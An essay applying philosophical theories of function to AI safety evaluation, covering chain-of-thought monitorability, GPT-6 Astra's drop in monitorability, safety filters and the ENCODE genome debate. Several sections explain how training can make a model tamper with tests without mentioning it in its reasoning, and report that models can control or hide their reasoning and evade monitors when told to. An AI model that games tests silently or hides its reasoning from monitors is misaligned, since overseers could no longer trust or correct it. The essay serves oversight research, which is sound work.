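Developers typically train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, the reward-based method they also use for refusals. Korbak and colleagues point out that the chain of thought isn't scored itself, so training shapes it only through the answers it leads to. The text can therefore contain things that would lower the model's score if they appeared in an answer, such as a plan to cheat, and much of its value to a monitor comes from this.

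On the causal-role account, if the system is the model together with a monitor that relies on the chain of thought, and the capacity is catching misbehavior, then one function of the chain of thought is to supply evidence. It doesn't have that function in a copy of the model that runs without a monitor, even though the copy writes the same text.

On the history-based account, by contrast, if training counts as selection, it selected the text for helping the model reach right answers. The score didn't depend on whether a monitor could learn anything from the text, so the text's usefulness for oversight is a by-product. Similarly, doctors use the sound of a heartbeat to check the heart, but that sound is a by-product of pumping blood.

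One might object that the chain of thought is readable because the model learned in pretraining from explanations that people wrote for other people. On Millikan's account, a copy can inherit the function of its original, so perhaps the model's explanations inherit the function of informing readers. But pretraining rewards a model for predicting a text whether or not the text ever informed anyone, so a muddled explanation counts as much as a clear one of the same length.

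### When a by-product is reliable

Some by-products are very dependable. A heart's sounds come mainly from its valves closing, so a natural heart can hardly pump in silence. But some artificial pumps circulate blood in a continuous stream, so a patient with one may have no pulse that a doctor can feel, and the doctor loses a useful sign.

Whether the chain of thought is this dependable depends on whether the model needs it. Nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, in which information passes up through a stack of layers to produce each token. Korbak and colleagues explain that information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the tokens the model writes. If a model can do ten dependent steps of reasoning per token, a plan that takes sixty such steps has to pass through the text at least five times. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity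 to think out loud and contrast it with a propensity to do so, where the model could manage without the text but tends to write it anyway.

Evidence based on a model's need to write out its reasoning should last longer than evidence based on its tendency to do so. But even that need guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. The incriminating part may be easy enough to work out without writing it down, and the model could in principle give words private meanings. As models improve, they also need written reasoning for fewer tasks.

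A change in architecture could shrink it suddenly. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a recent change at OpenAI that lets a model compute for longer before it writes each token. If the model in the example could do thirty steps per token, the sixty-step plan would need to pass through the text only once. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra uses such a design, the looped Transformer, and that several safety experts were alarmed mainly because other companies might copy and extend it.

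Readability can also decline without a new architecture. Korbak and colleagues note that when developers score only answers, nothing rewards the model for keeping to ordinary English, and earlier research found that language models can drift away from it. A penalty for long chains, which developers may add to save money, could remove steps that a monitor needs but that aren't necessary for reaching the answer.

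### Rewarding the text for looking safe

Developers could try to solve the problem by scoring the chain of thought as well. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a program that passes its tests. Honest attempts pass 30% of the time, and tampering with the tests works 90% of the time. The developers add a grader that reads the chain of thought and subtracts 1 point whenever the text mentions tampering. The average scores are then:

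- honest work: 0.3;
- tampering and mentioning it: 0.9 − 1 = −0.1;
- tampering without mentioning it: 0.9.

The penalty makes open tampering the worst choice, but silent tampering is still the best, and a larger penalty wouldn't change that. Training would select the text for looking safe, and the monitor would lose its evidence. If the model couldn't tamper without writing about it, however, the same penalty would favor honest work, so it matters here too whether the model needs the text in order to tamper.

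Pressure on the chain of thought can also be indirect. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the model to write pleasant answers may affect both. If human raters see the reasoning, it may influence how they rate the answer. Korbak and colleagues also worry that showing the reasoning to users would push companies to make it look safe, to avoid legal trouble and embarrassment. But they think a developer might reasonably score the reasoning if doing so made the model much better behaved and only slightly less monitorable.

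OpenAI tries to avoid putting this pressure on the chain of thought. In 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally exposed the chain of thought to automated graders in some of its training. In the announcement, reposted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence of lower monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

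In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This removes an incentive for the reasoning text to become misleading, but it doesn't reward the text for being informative. Korbak and colleagues think developers may still favor less revealing text over several rounds of training if they use a monitor to find training tasks that encourage cheating and then fix those tasks.

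### Measurements before GPT-6 Astra

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defined monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behavior. The paper uses three kinds of test. In the first, testers change something, such as by adding a hint to a question, and the monitor must judge whether the change influenced the answer. In the second, the monitor must identify the steps a model took on a problem with few possible solutions. In the third, it must predict a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

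The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

OpenAI found that models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time didn't seem to reduce monitorability much on average. But on some tasks that needed little reasoning, the chains of thought got shorter during training and monitorability fell. If monitorability is a by-product of reasoning, we would expect it to fade first on tasks like these.

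A study from March 2026 measured how well models can control their chain of thought when told to. For example, testers asked a model to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. High controllability is a bad sign because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to make it misleading. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports success rates from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models below 10%. Reinforcement learning reduced controllability more than tenfold.

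### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models.

The monitor in these tests was another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it only the chain of thought, only the tested model's actions and outputs, or everything.

When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on the older GPT-5.6 Sol at most text lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter chains, which often left out the evidence and were sometimes empty. The gap narrowed when the chains were longer. The monitor did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol when it saw only the actions and outputs, but generally did worse on Astra when it saw all three.

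*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility, which is how easily a reader can follow the text, and coverage, which is how much of the necessary reasoning it contains. Astra's short chains mainly lack coverage, so a monitor can understand every word of a two-line chain and still not learn why the model acted as it did.

Chain length doesn't fully explain Astra's lower monitorability. In Patient Opinion, a test on health questions, Astra was less monitorable than the older model even when their chains were equally long. The testers' intervention shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed independent of the intervention. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the intervention's influence more often than the older model's did.

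Controllability also rose sharply. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction about its reasoning in 60.9% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. These figures can't be compared directly with those from March, because shorter chains are easier to control, but Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, whereas controllability fell in the March study. OpenAI also reports that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a similar finding about Astra's successor.

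OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of the chain of thought, and doesn't think architecture explains the rise in controllability. It found that controllability rose along with the ability to do tasks without any written reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the tasks Astra can do this way may now be about ten times longer, measured by the time a person would need. If OpenAI is right about the grading, monitorability fell without anyone rewarding the text for looking safe. The by-product argument predicts this, though one model is limited evidence.

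A newer study by Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, supports the same view. They studied two indirect signs of monitorability: controllability and the ability to do without written reasoning. Models could do more without written reasoning if they had become better at predicting text in pretraining or had some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. Pachocki and colleagues call these signs imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale.

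### Can developers give the text a purpose?

Developers might reply that the text is no longer just a by-product, because they now keep it readable on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls this "a core goal of the research program", and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

This reply is right about design function. On the ICE theory, a use plan backed by evidence can give an existing thing a new function. OpenAI has published a plan to keep graders away from the chain of thought and have monitors read it, along with some evidence. Under this plan, an empty chain of thought before a correct answer is a failure, though it may be a success for training. But the evidence is weaker for Astra than for earlier models, especially when its chains are short, so OpenAI has less justification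 for claiming that Astra's chain of thought has this function.

A design function doesn't keep the text readable. If the fallen stone in Cummins's example starts to lean, the local people can prop it up, and it will stay where they put it. But a developer has to train each new model, and training shapes the model according to what is rewarded rather than what the developer hopes to preserve. We can predict from the developer's intention what the developer will do if monitorability falls, such as delay a release, but we need to look at the training to predict whether it will fall.

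Developers who intend a chain of thought to make a model monitorable can also select for that. Korbak and colleagues suggest that if monitorability declines during training, a developer might return to an earlier saved version of the model. A developer who regularly did this would give the text's informativeness a selected-effect function, at least on Garson's account. But choosing among twenty saved versions is a weak influence compared with many thousands of training steps that reward only the answer.

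Competition makes this choice harder. Fortune quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warning that other companies might go further "even if OpenAI doesn't". He called for an industry standard on monitorability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports that OpenAI has since proposed that the first safety check companies share should test monitorability. The proposal doesn't specify what score a model would need.

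Another option is to reward informativeness during training itself. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought *C* for its mutual information with the model's output *Y*:

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

Here *H*(*Y*) measures how uncertain the output is before we read the chain, and *H*(*Y* | *C*) measures how uncertain it is after. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and the chain reveals which, the chain carries one bit of information. The method needs no monitor, so it doesn't reward the text for satisfying one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose chains had become less monitorable through earlier training, and monitorability improved in all three.

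In those models, the text was selected because it informed a reader about the output, so they are the clearest case for a selected-effect function close to oversight. But predicting an output is easier than explaining it. A chain that ends with "so the answer is B" may let a reader predict the output with certainty without mentioning the hint that led the model to choose B.

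## Which notion of function answers which evaluation question?

An evaluator who reports that a filter "performs a safety function" may be right on one notion of function and wrong on another. Biologists had a public dispute of this kind after the ENCODE project, a large effort to map the working parts of human DNA, announced in 2012 that about 80% of the genome had a function. Critics thought the true figure was probably under 10%. They disputed some of ENCODE's methods, but much of the gap arose because the two sides meant different things by "function".

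### How 80% of the genome got a function

In *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome*, the ENCODE Project Consortium (2012) combined 1,640 datasets covering 147 cell types. It counted a stretch of DNA as functional if the stretch encodes a product, such as a protein, or shows a reproducible biochemical signature, for example because a cell copies it into RNA or a protein attaches to it. It found that 80.4% of the genome took part in at least one such biochemical event in at least one cell type.

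The same article gives much smaller figures for narrower criteria. Excluding RNA copies and some widespread chemical marks reduces the share to 44.2%. Regions where the DNA lies open or regulatory proteins attach make up 19.4%, and the strictest criterion gives 8.5%. Comparisons between species suggested that natural selection was preserving 3–8% of the genome, though the consortium noted that other analyses gave much higher estimates.

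*On the Immortality of Television Sets* (Graur, Zheng and colleagues, 2013) uses the selected-effect notion of function to argue against the claim that 80% of the genome is functional. DNA mutates all the time, and selection tends to remove mutations that harm useful stretches. If 80% of the genome is functional but selection preserves less than 10%, then at least 70% of the genome consists of working parts that no mutation can damage, which Graur and his colleagues found absurd.

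Doolittle (2013), in *Is junk DNA bunk?*, proposed a thought experiment about species with far more DNA than we have, such as lungfish. If ENCODE's methods found about as many functional elements in a lungfish as in a person, most of the lungfish's extra DNA would be junk, or at best have some structural role. If they found many times more, then either lungfish are much more complex than people, or they spread the same functions over more DNA, or ENCODE's definition counts many sites that make no difference to the organism.

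Much of this DNA does have a history of selection, but not for benefiting the organism. About half of our genome consists of elements that spread because they were good at getting themselves copied. According to *On causal roles and selected effects*, such elements have functions "for themselves, not for us". Similarly, a filter that a company keeps only because it helps with marketing has been selected, but not for making the system safer.

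### The defence of ENCODE

Kellis, Wold and colleagues (2014), in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome*, replied on the project's behalf that biologists look for function in three ways, each of which misses something. Geneticists alter a stretch of DNA and watch for an effect, but they may see none if another stretch does the same job. Evolutionary biologists look for DNA that has stayed similar across species, so they miss nearly all functions that only humans have. Biochemists measure activity. One stretch near the genes for haemoglobin raises the activity of a gene in experiments, yet shows almost no sign that selection has preserved it across mammals.

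Others went further in ENCODE's defence. Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, called the argument from conservation circular, because biologists measure conservation partly by comparing DNA with sequences they assume have no function. Germain, Ratti and Boem (2014) argued that selection is only one way to pick out the functions that matter, and an imperfect one. ENCODE's aims are largely biomedical, and a stretch of DNA can affect someone's risk of disease whether or not selection ever favoured it. Germain and colleagues took the 80% figure to refer to DNA that is active and very likely to have a causal role in something medical researchers care about.

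That reading depends mostly on the words "very likely". On Cummins's account, a part has a function only if its activity helps to explain some capacity of the system, and a reproducible signature shows only that something happens at a certain place. Kellis and colleagues concede this. They note that the protein GATA1 attaches to many sites where nobody has detected any effect on genes. They also found that 70% of the DNA that cells copy into one common class of RNA yields less than about one copy per cell, and some of those copies may be noise. So the 80% is best understood as a count of candidates for causal-role functions.

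A filter's log, like a biochemical signature, records activity. It can show that the filter gave 1,000 messages a high score, but not whether those scores led the chatbot to withhold anything dangerous.

Both sides later changed their positions. In *Distinguishing between "function" and "effect" in genome biology* (2014), Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues suggested that biologists could settle part of the dispute by agreeing that all parts of the genome have effects but only some have functions. In *Reply to Brunet and Doolittle* (2014), ENCODE scientists accepted that distinguishing selected effects from causal roles is useful and said their catalogue contains both. By 2020, according to *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, the project was defining functional elements partly by activities "with mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation". This definition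 is much closer to Cummins's account of function, because it names the capacity that the activity must contribute to.

### One notion or several?

Pluralists think biology needs both notions. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued for this in *Functions: Consensus without Unity* (1993). He saw no reason to look for one definition that covers both, since they answer different questions, and he thought attempts to build one had made each notion worse.

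Allen and Bekoff, in *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, reached a similar position after first leaving the two notions "in tension with one another". They prefer the historical notion for most, but not all, claims about function in biology. They also separate function from design. Scratching fleas is a function of a dog's paws, but on their view the paws aren't designed for it unless selection has modified them to do it better. Similarly, if a company keeps a weapons filter because it also happens to stop spam, stopping spam becomes one of the filter's selected-effect functions, even if no engineer has adjusted the filter for spam or tested it on any.

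Philip Kitcher tried to unify the notions in *Function and Design* (1993). He argued that a thing's function is what it is designed to do, and that the design can come from a person's intentions or from natural selection. He allows the link between a function and either source to be indirect. Suppose you are building a machine and haven't noticed that two of its parts need to be connected. You drop a screw, which lodges between them and connects them. Kitcher says the screw has the function of connecting the parts, though you never intended it to, because the machine can't do what you designed it to do without that connection.

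This design-based account handles some awkward cases well. The old bug that cuts off long attack messages is like the screw, because the developers designed the chatbot to resist attacks and the bug helps it do so. But if nobody designed the chatbot to withhold chemistry homework, blocking homework isn't a function of the filter, a distinction we can't make using Cummins's account. However, the design-based account excludes contributions to anything outside the design, including those an evaluator most needs to know about, such as a filter's contribution to an attacker's ability to probe the system.

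Paul Davies also unified the notions in *The Nature of Natural Norms* (2000), but by treating selected-effect functions as causal-role functions. He argues that a population evolving by natural selection is itself a system with capacities, and that a trait's selected-effect function is what it contributes to that larger system. By the same reasoning, a company that tries five filters and keeps two is a system for choosing filters. Whatever those two did that led the company to keep them is their causal-role function within that system, so we don't need a separate historical notion.

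Davies also argued in *Malfunctions* (2000) that the historical notion can't explain broken parts. If an organ must be able to do what selection favored to count as a heart, then an organ that can't pump isn't a heart, so it can't be a malfunctioning one. Defenders can reply that an organ is a heart by descent, whatever it can do now. This reply seems right, and it is even easier to make for software, since a corrupted filter is plainly still a copy of the vendor's filter.

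A unified notion of function would spare an evaluator the choice between notions that pluralists face, but the evaluator would still have to choose between systems or between aims. If Davies is right, we have to decide whether the system is the chatbot or the company's purchasing process, and the same filter may withhold recipes in one and win contracts in the other. If Kitcher is right, we have to find out what the developers designed the whole chatbot to do, and they may have wanted it to be both cautious and helpful.

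### Testing a function claim by its use

We can ask what a statement about function adds to a particular inquiry without settling how to define function. Van Eck and Weber (2014) do this for artifacts in *Function Ascription and Explanation*. They hold that a good explanation mentions the factors that made a difference to what happened and leaves out the rest, and they check whether statements about function help meet this standard.

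The word "function" doesn't help much when we ask why somebody produced a thing. We could say that people produced the computer mouse because Douglas Engelbart justifiably ascribed to it the function of indicating positions on a screen. But we learn more from what he wanted to achieve, how he planned for people to use the mouse, what evidence he had and whom he persuaded, and we can explain all of that without the word "function". Similarly, "the chatbot has a filter because the filter's function is to block weapons requests" is at best shorthand for an explanation that cites the memo, the test results and the meeting at which managers approved the budget.

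Functions are much more useful when something goes wrong. Van Eck and Weber use an example from an engineering method for diagnosing faults. The method describes a car's brake lights by a trigger (the driver presses the pedal), an effect (the lamps light up) and a purpose (to warn the driver behind). If someone presses the pedal and the lamps stay dark, an engineer checks the lamp circuit and the switch that connects it to the pedal. If the lamps are on when nobody is pressing the pedal, the engineer starts with the switch. A complete account of the wiring would also contain the answer, but it would be harder to find among the details that working and broken cars share.

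We can describe a filter the same way. The trigger is a request for a weapon, the effect is a block, and the purpose is to keep the answer from the user. The filter can miss a trigger, such as a request written in Welsh, or block without one, as when it stops a homework question. The purpose can also fail when the trigger and effect both occur. In one of Anthropic's tests, an output classifier correctly flagged an answer, but the surrounding software kept sending it for a while.

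Van Eck and Weber think that explaining how a working artifact does something requires the full mechanism, with functions as a guide to which activities belong in it. Functions become important in redesign, when an engineer wants to claim that "component b functions better than component a". Their example is an electric wok. A heating coil and a halogen lamp both turn electricity into radiation, so describing only what they do doesn't rank one above the other. By referring to their functions, the engineer can claim that the lamp does the job better.

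Judging something "better" still requires a standard, and the wok's designers set one when they decided that it should heat evenly. The comparison therefore uses two notions of function, one for the measured contribution and another for the purpose. Van Eck and Weber's test also concerns explanation and redesign, while evaluators of safety components have to make predictions and may have to say who was at fault.

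### Three notions and five tasks

The table sets the three notions against five things an evaluator might have to do.

| Task | Causal-role function | Selected-effect function | Design function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how a system refuses | Main source | Suggests what to look for | A first diagram, to be checked |
| Judge whether a part failed | Locates the fault | A standard when no specification exists | The usual standard |
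| Compare two filters | The measurement | Little use | The meaning of "better" |
| Predict behavior after a change of model | Main source for separate parts | Main source for parts that training reshapes | A guide to what developers will try to fix |
| Assign responsibility after an incident | What the part contributed to the harm | What people knowingly kept | What people promised |

To explain how a chatbot declined a question about making chlorine gas, we find out whether the filter blocked the question or the model declined it, then which parts of the model mattered and what they did. The explanation would be the same if the filter's makers had built it to stop spam. The makers' diagram is a good place to start, though it may not match the system as it now runs. A refusal mechanism has no diagram, but knowing what training rewarded may suggest what the mechanism responds to. An investigator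 who looked only for parts with a protective purpose would overlook the attention heads that suppress refusals.

We can't tell whether a filter has failed from its measured contribution alone, which can fall to zero just because a new model declines everything the filter used to catch. If a filter stops catching requests in French, whether it has failed depends on whether catching them was part of its specification. A trained refusal mechanism may have no specification beyond a general policy. In that case, we can judge it against the examples that developers rewarded, though these are a poor standard if labellers marked them wrongly.

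### Which of two filters is better?

Suppose the company whose chatbot faced 1,000 harmful requests is considering replacing its filter. The model alone declines 850 of them. Tested alone, the old filter stops 900 and the new one stops 880, so the old filter scores higher on component tests. But the new filter catches 135 of the 150 requests that the model would answer, while the old one catches only 110. With the new filter, the whole system stops 985 requests instead of 960.

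So the new filter functions better in this system but worse in front of a model with no safety training. The company could buy the wrong filter even if both vendors' advertisements are true.

The result also depends on what the company wants. Suppose the old filter adds 50 wrong refusals for every 10,000 harmless requests, and the new one adds 150. For the school service, which gets 100,000 chemistry questions a week, ten of them dangerous, the new filter would stop about one more dangerous request every four weeks and block about 4,000 more homework questions in the same period. The new filter is better if the specification mentions only weapons, but the old one may be better if it also protects homework, depending on how much harm a single dangerous answer could do.

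The history of selection adds very little here. The old filter may have survived five annual reviews, but that doesn't make it stop more requests. How the reviewers chose it can matter, though. If they kept whichever filter scored highest on a public set of test prompts, its score on those prompts is a poor guide to how it will do on others.

### A new model behind the same filter

When a company changes its model, each safeguard's design function usually stays the same, but its effects may change. A filter that reads only the user's request will still stop the same requests when tested alone, but someone has to measure again how many of those the new model would otherwise answer. An output filter's effects are harder to predict, because the new model may phrase its dangerous answers differently. The change affects probes most, because they read activations, which have a different layout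 in a different model. The old probe's scores may be meaningless until engineers retrain it.

All of these parts are for detecting dangerous requests or answers, so we can't predict from their purpose which of them will stop working. To predict that, we need to know what each part reads and how it contributes to the system. Kellis and colleagues make a similar point about DNA, where biochemical and genetic evidence of function is specific to a type of cell and its conditions, so a result from blood cells may not hold in liver cells.

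Parts made by training are different, because a new round of training may remake them. If the developers still reward refusals of dangerous questions, we can expect the new model to refuse such questions, though perhaps through different internal parts. By-products, such as a readable chain of thought or the bug that cuts off long messages, are less likely to last, though some do last for years. The next engineer to rewrite the file containing the bug will probably remove it. The developers' intentions mostly help us predict what the developers will do.

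### After an incident

Suppose a pupil in Wales asks the school chatbot in Welsh how to make a poisonous gas, the chatbot explains, and several people get hurt. Investigators find that the filter gave the request a low score and that the model then answered it.

They can establish the filter's causal role by replaying the request with a filter that understands Welsh. If that filter blocks it, the original filter's miss made a difference. But a part can contribute to harm without its makers being to blame. If the chatbot includes a program that translates Welsh into English for the model, the pupil couldn't have got the answer without it. We still wouldn't hold the program's makers responsible, because it did exactly what they had promised.

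The documents can help investigators narrow down which party was at fault. If the vendor stated in the manual that the filter works only in English, the company that sold the chatbot to Welsh schools used the filter outside its use plan. If the vendor promised in the manual that the filter works in Welsh but never tested it on a Welsh request, the vendor made a claim it couldn't justify. A purpose that the designers never communicated wouldn't help the investigators here, because they need to know what one party told another.

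The reasons people kept the filter can also affect judgments about responsibility. Suppose an engineer at the chatbot company had reported the missing Welsh coverage in the spring, and managers kept the filter anyway because it reassured customers. Emails showing that reassurance was the filter's selected-effect function would also show what the managers knew. This evidence alone would not settle who is legally liable, which depends on the applicable law.

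### Can a developer pick the flattering description?

If several notions of function are legitimate, a developer can seemingly use whichever makes a component look best. The developer can cite a filter's purpose when it catches almost nothing beyond what the model would have declined anyway, or a part's contribution when it happens to stop an attack but was never meant for safety. Even a filter with neither a good specification nor good results may have survived several reviews, which the developer can cite instead. In each case, the claim that the component performs a safety function would be true in some sense.

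However, the statement is too vague to refute, and pluralists have no reason to accept it. Under each notion, a claim about the filter's function is definite and could be false. A dated specification can show that blocking weapons requests was never the filter's purpose, and testing the system without the filter can show that the filter contributes nothing. The developer gains by switching between these claims without saying so, and a report can prevent this by stating five things.

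- The system, because a filter's contribution depends on the model behind it and on whatever other safeguards are running.
- The capacity, because on Cummins's account the same filter can help to withhold recipes and also help to keep answers fast.
- The intended purpose and its source, because we can't call a result a failure without a standard, and a developer could write a convenient one after seeing the results. The source might be a dated specification, the training examples or a decision to keep the part.
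- The measured contribution, with the comparison behind it, because a purpose is no evidence that anything works. If nobody has measured the contribution, the report should say that.
- The conditions, such as the language, the settings and the kind of attacker, because the result may not hold under others.

This list is inferred from the arguments about function. It overlaps with what AISI asks developers to show about safeguards, but no regulator or standards body has adopted it in this form.

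For the school's original filter, the entry might read:

- System: this year's chatbot, with the filter in front of the model and no other filter or monitor.
- Capacity: withholding help with chemical weapons.
- Intended purpose: blocking requests for such help while allowing school chemistry, according to a specification that the vendor dated before the tests.
- Measured contribution: compared with the model alone, 110 more of 1,000 harmful requests stopped and 50 more of 10,000 harmless ones refused.
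- Conditions: single messages in English at the default threshold, from people who didn't reword their requests after a block. Nobody has tested the filter in Welsh.

A developer could still call this filter a success, but would have to report the figure of 110 and the note about Welsh alongside that claim.

Sometimes an evaluator cannot find any record of what a part was meant to do, for example when a model comes without documentation. Palaeontologists have the same problem with fossils. Allen and colleagues describe how Martin Rudwick used the principles of mechanical engineering to infer what extinct animals' structures could do, without relying on a theory of how they evolved. An evaluator can infer a likely purpose from what a part does well, but should label it as an inference, because a part will automatically meet a standard derived from its own performance.

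A developer can also fill in all five items honestly but choose the capacity and test conditions that suit it best. It helps to fix both before testing and to let an outsider choose some of the requests. Where the figures appear also matters. ENCODE's article printed the 44.2%, the 19.4% and the 8.5% along with its definition of a functional element, so a careful reader could have worked out what the 80% meant. But its summary gave only the 80%, and people repeated that number.
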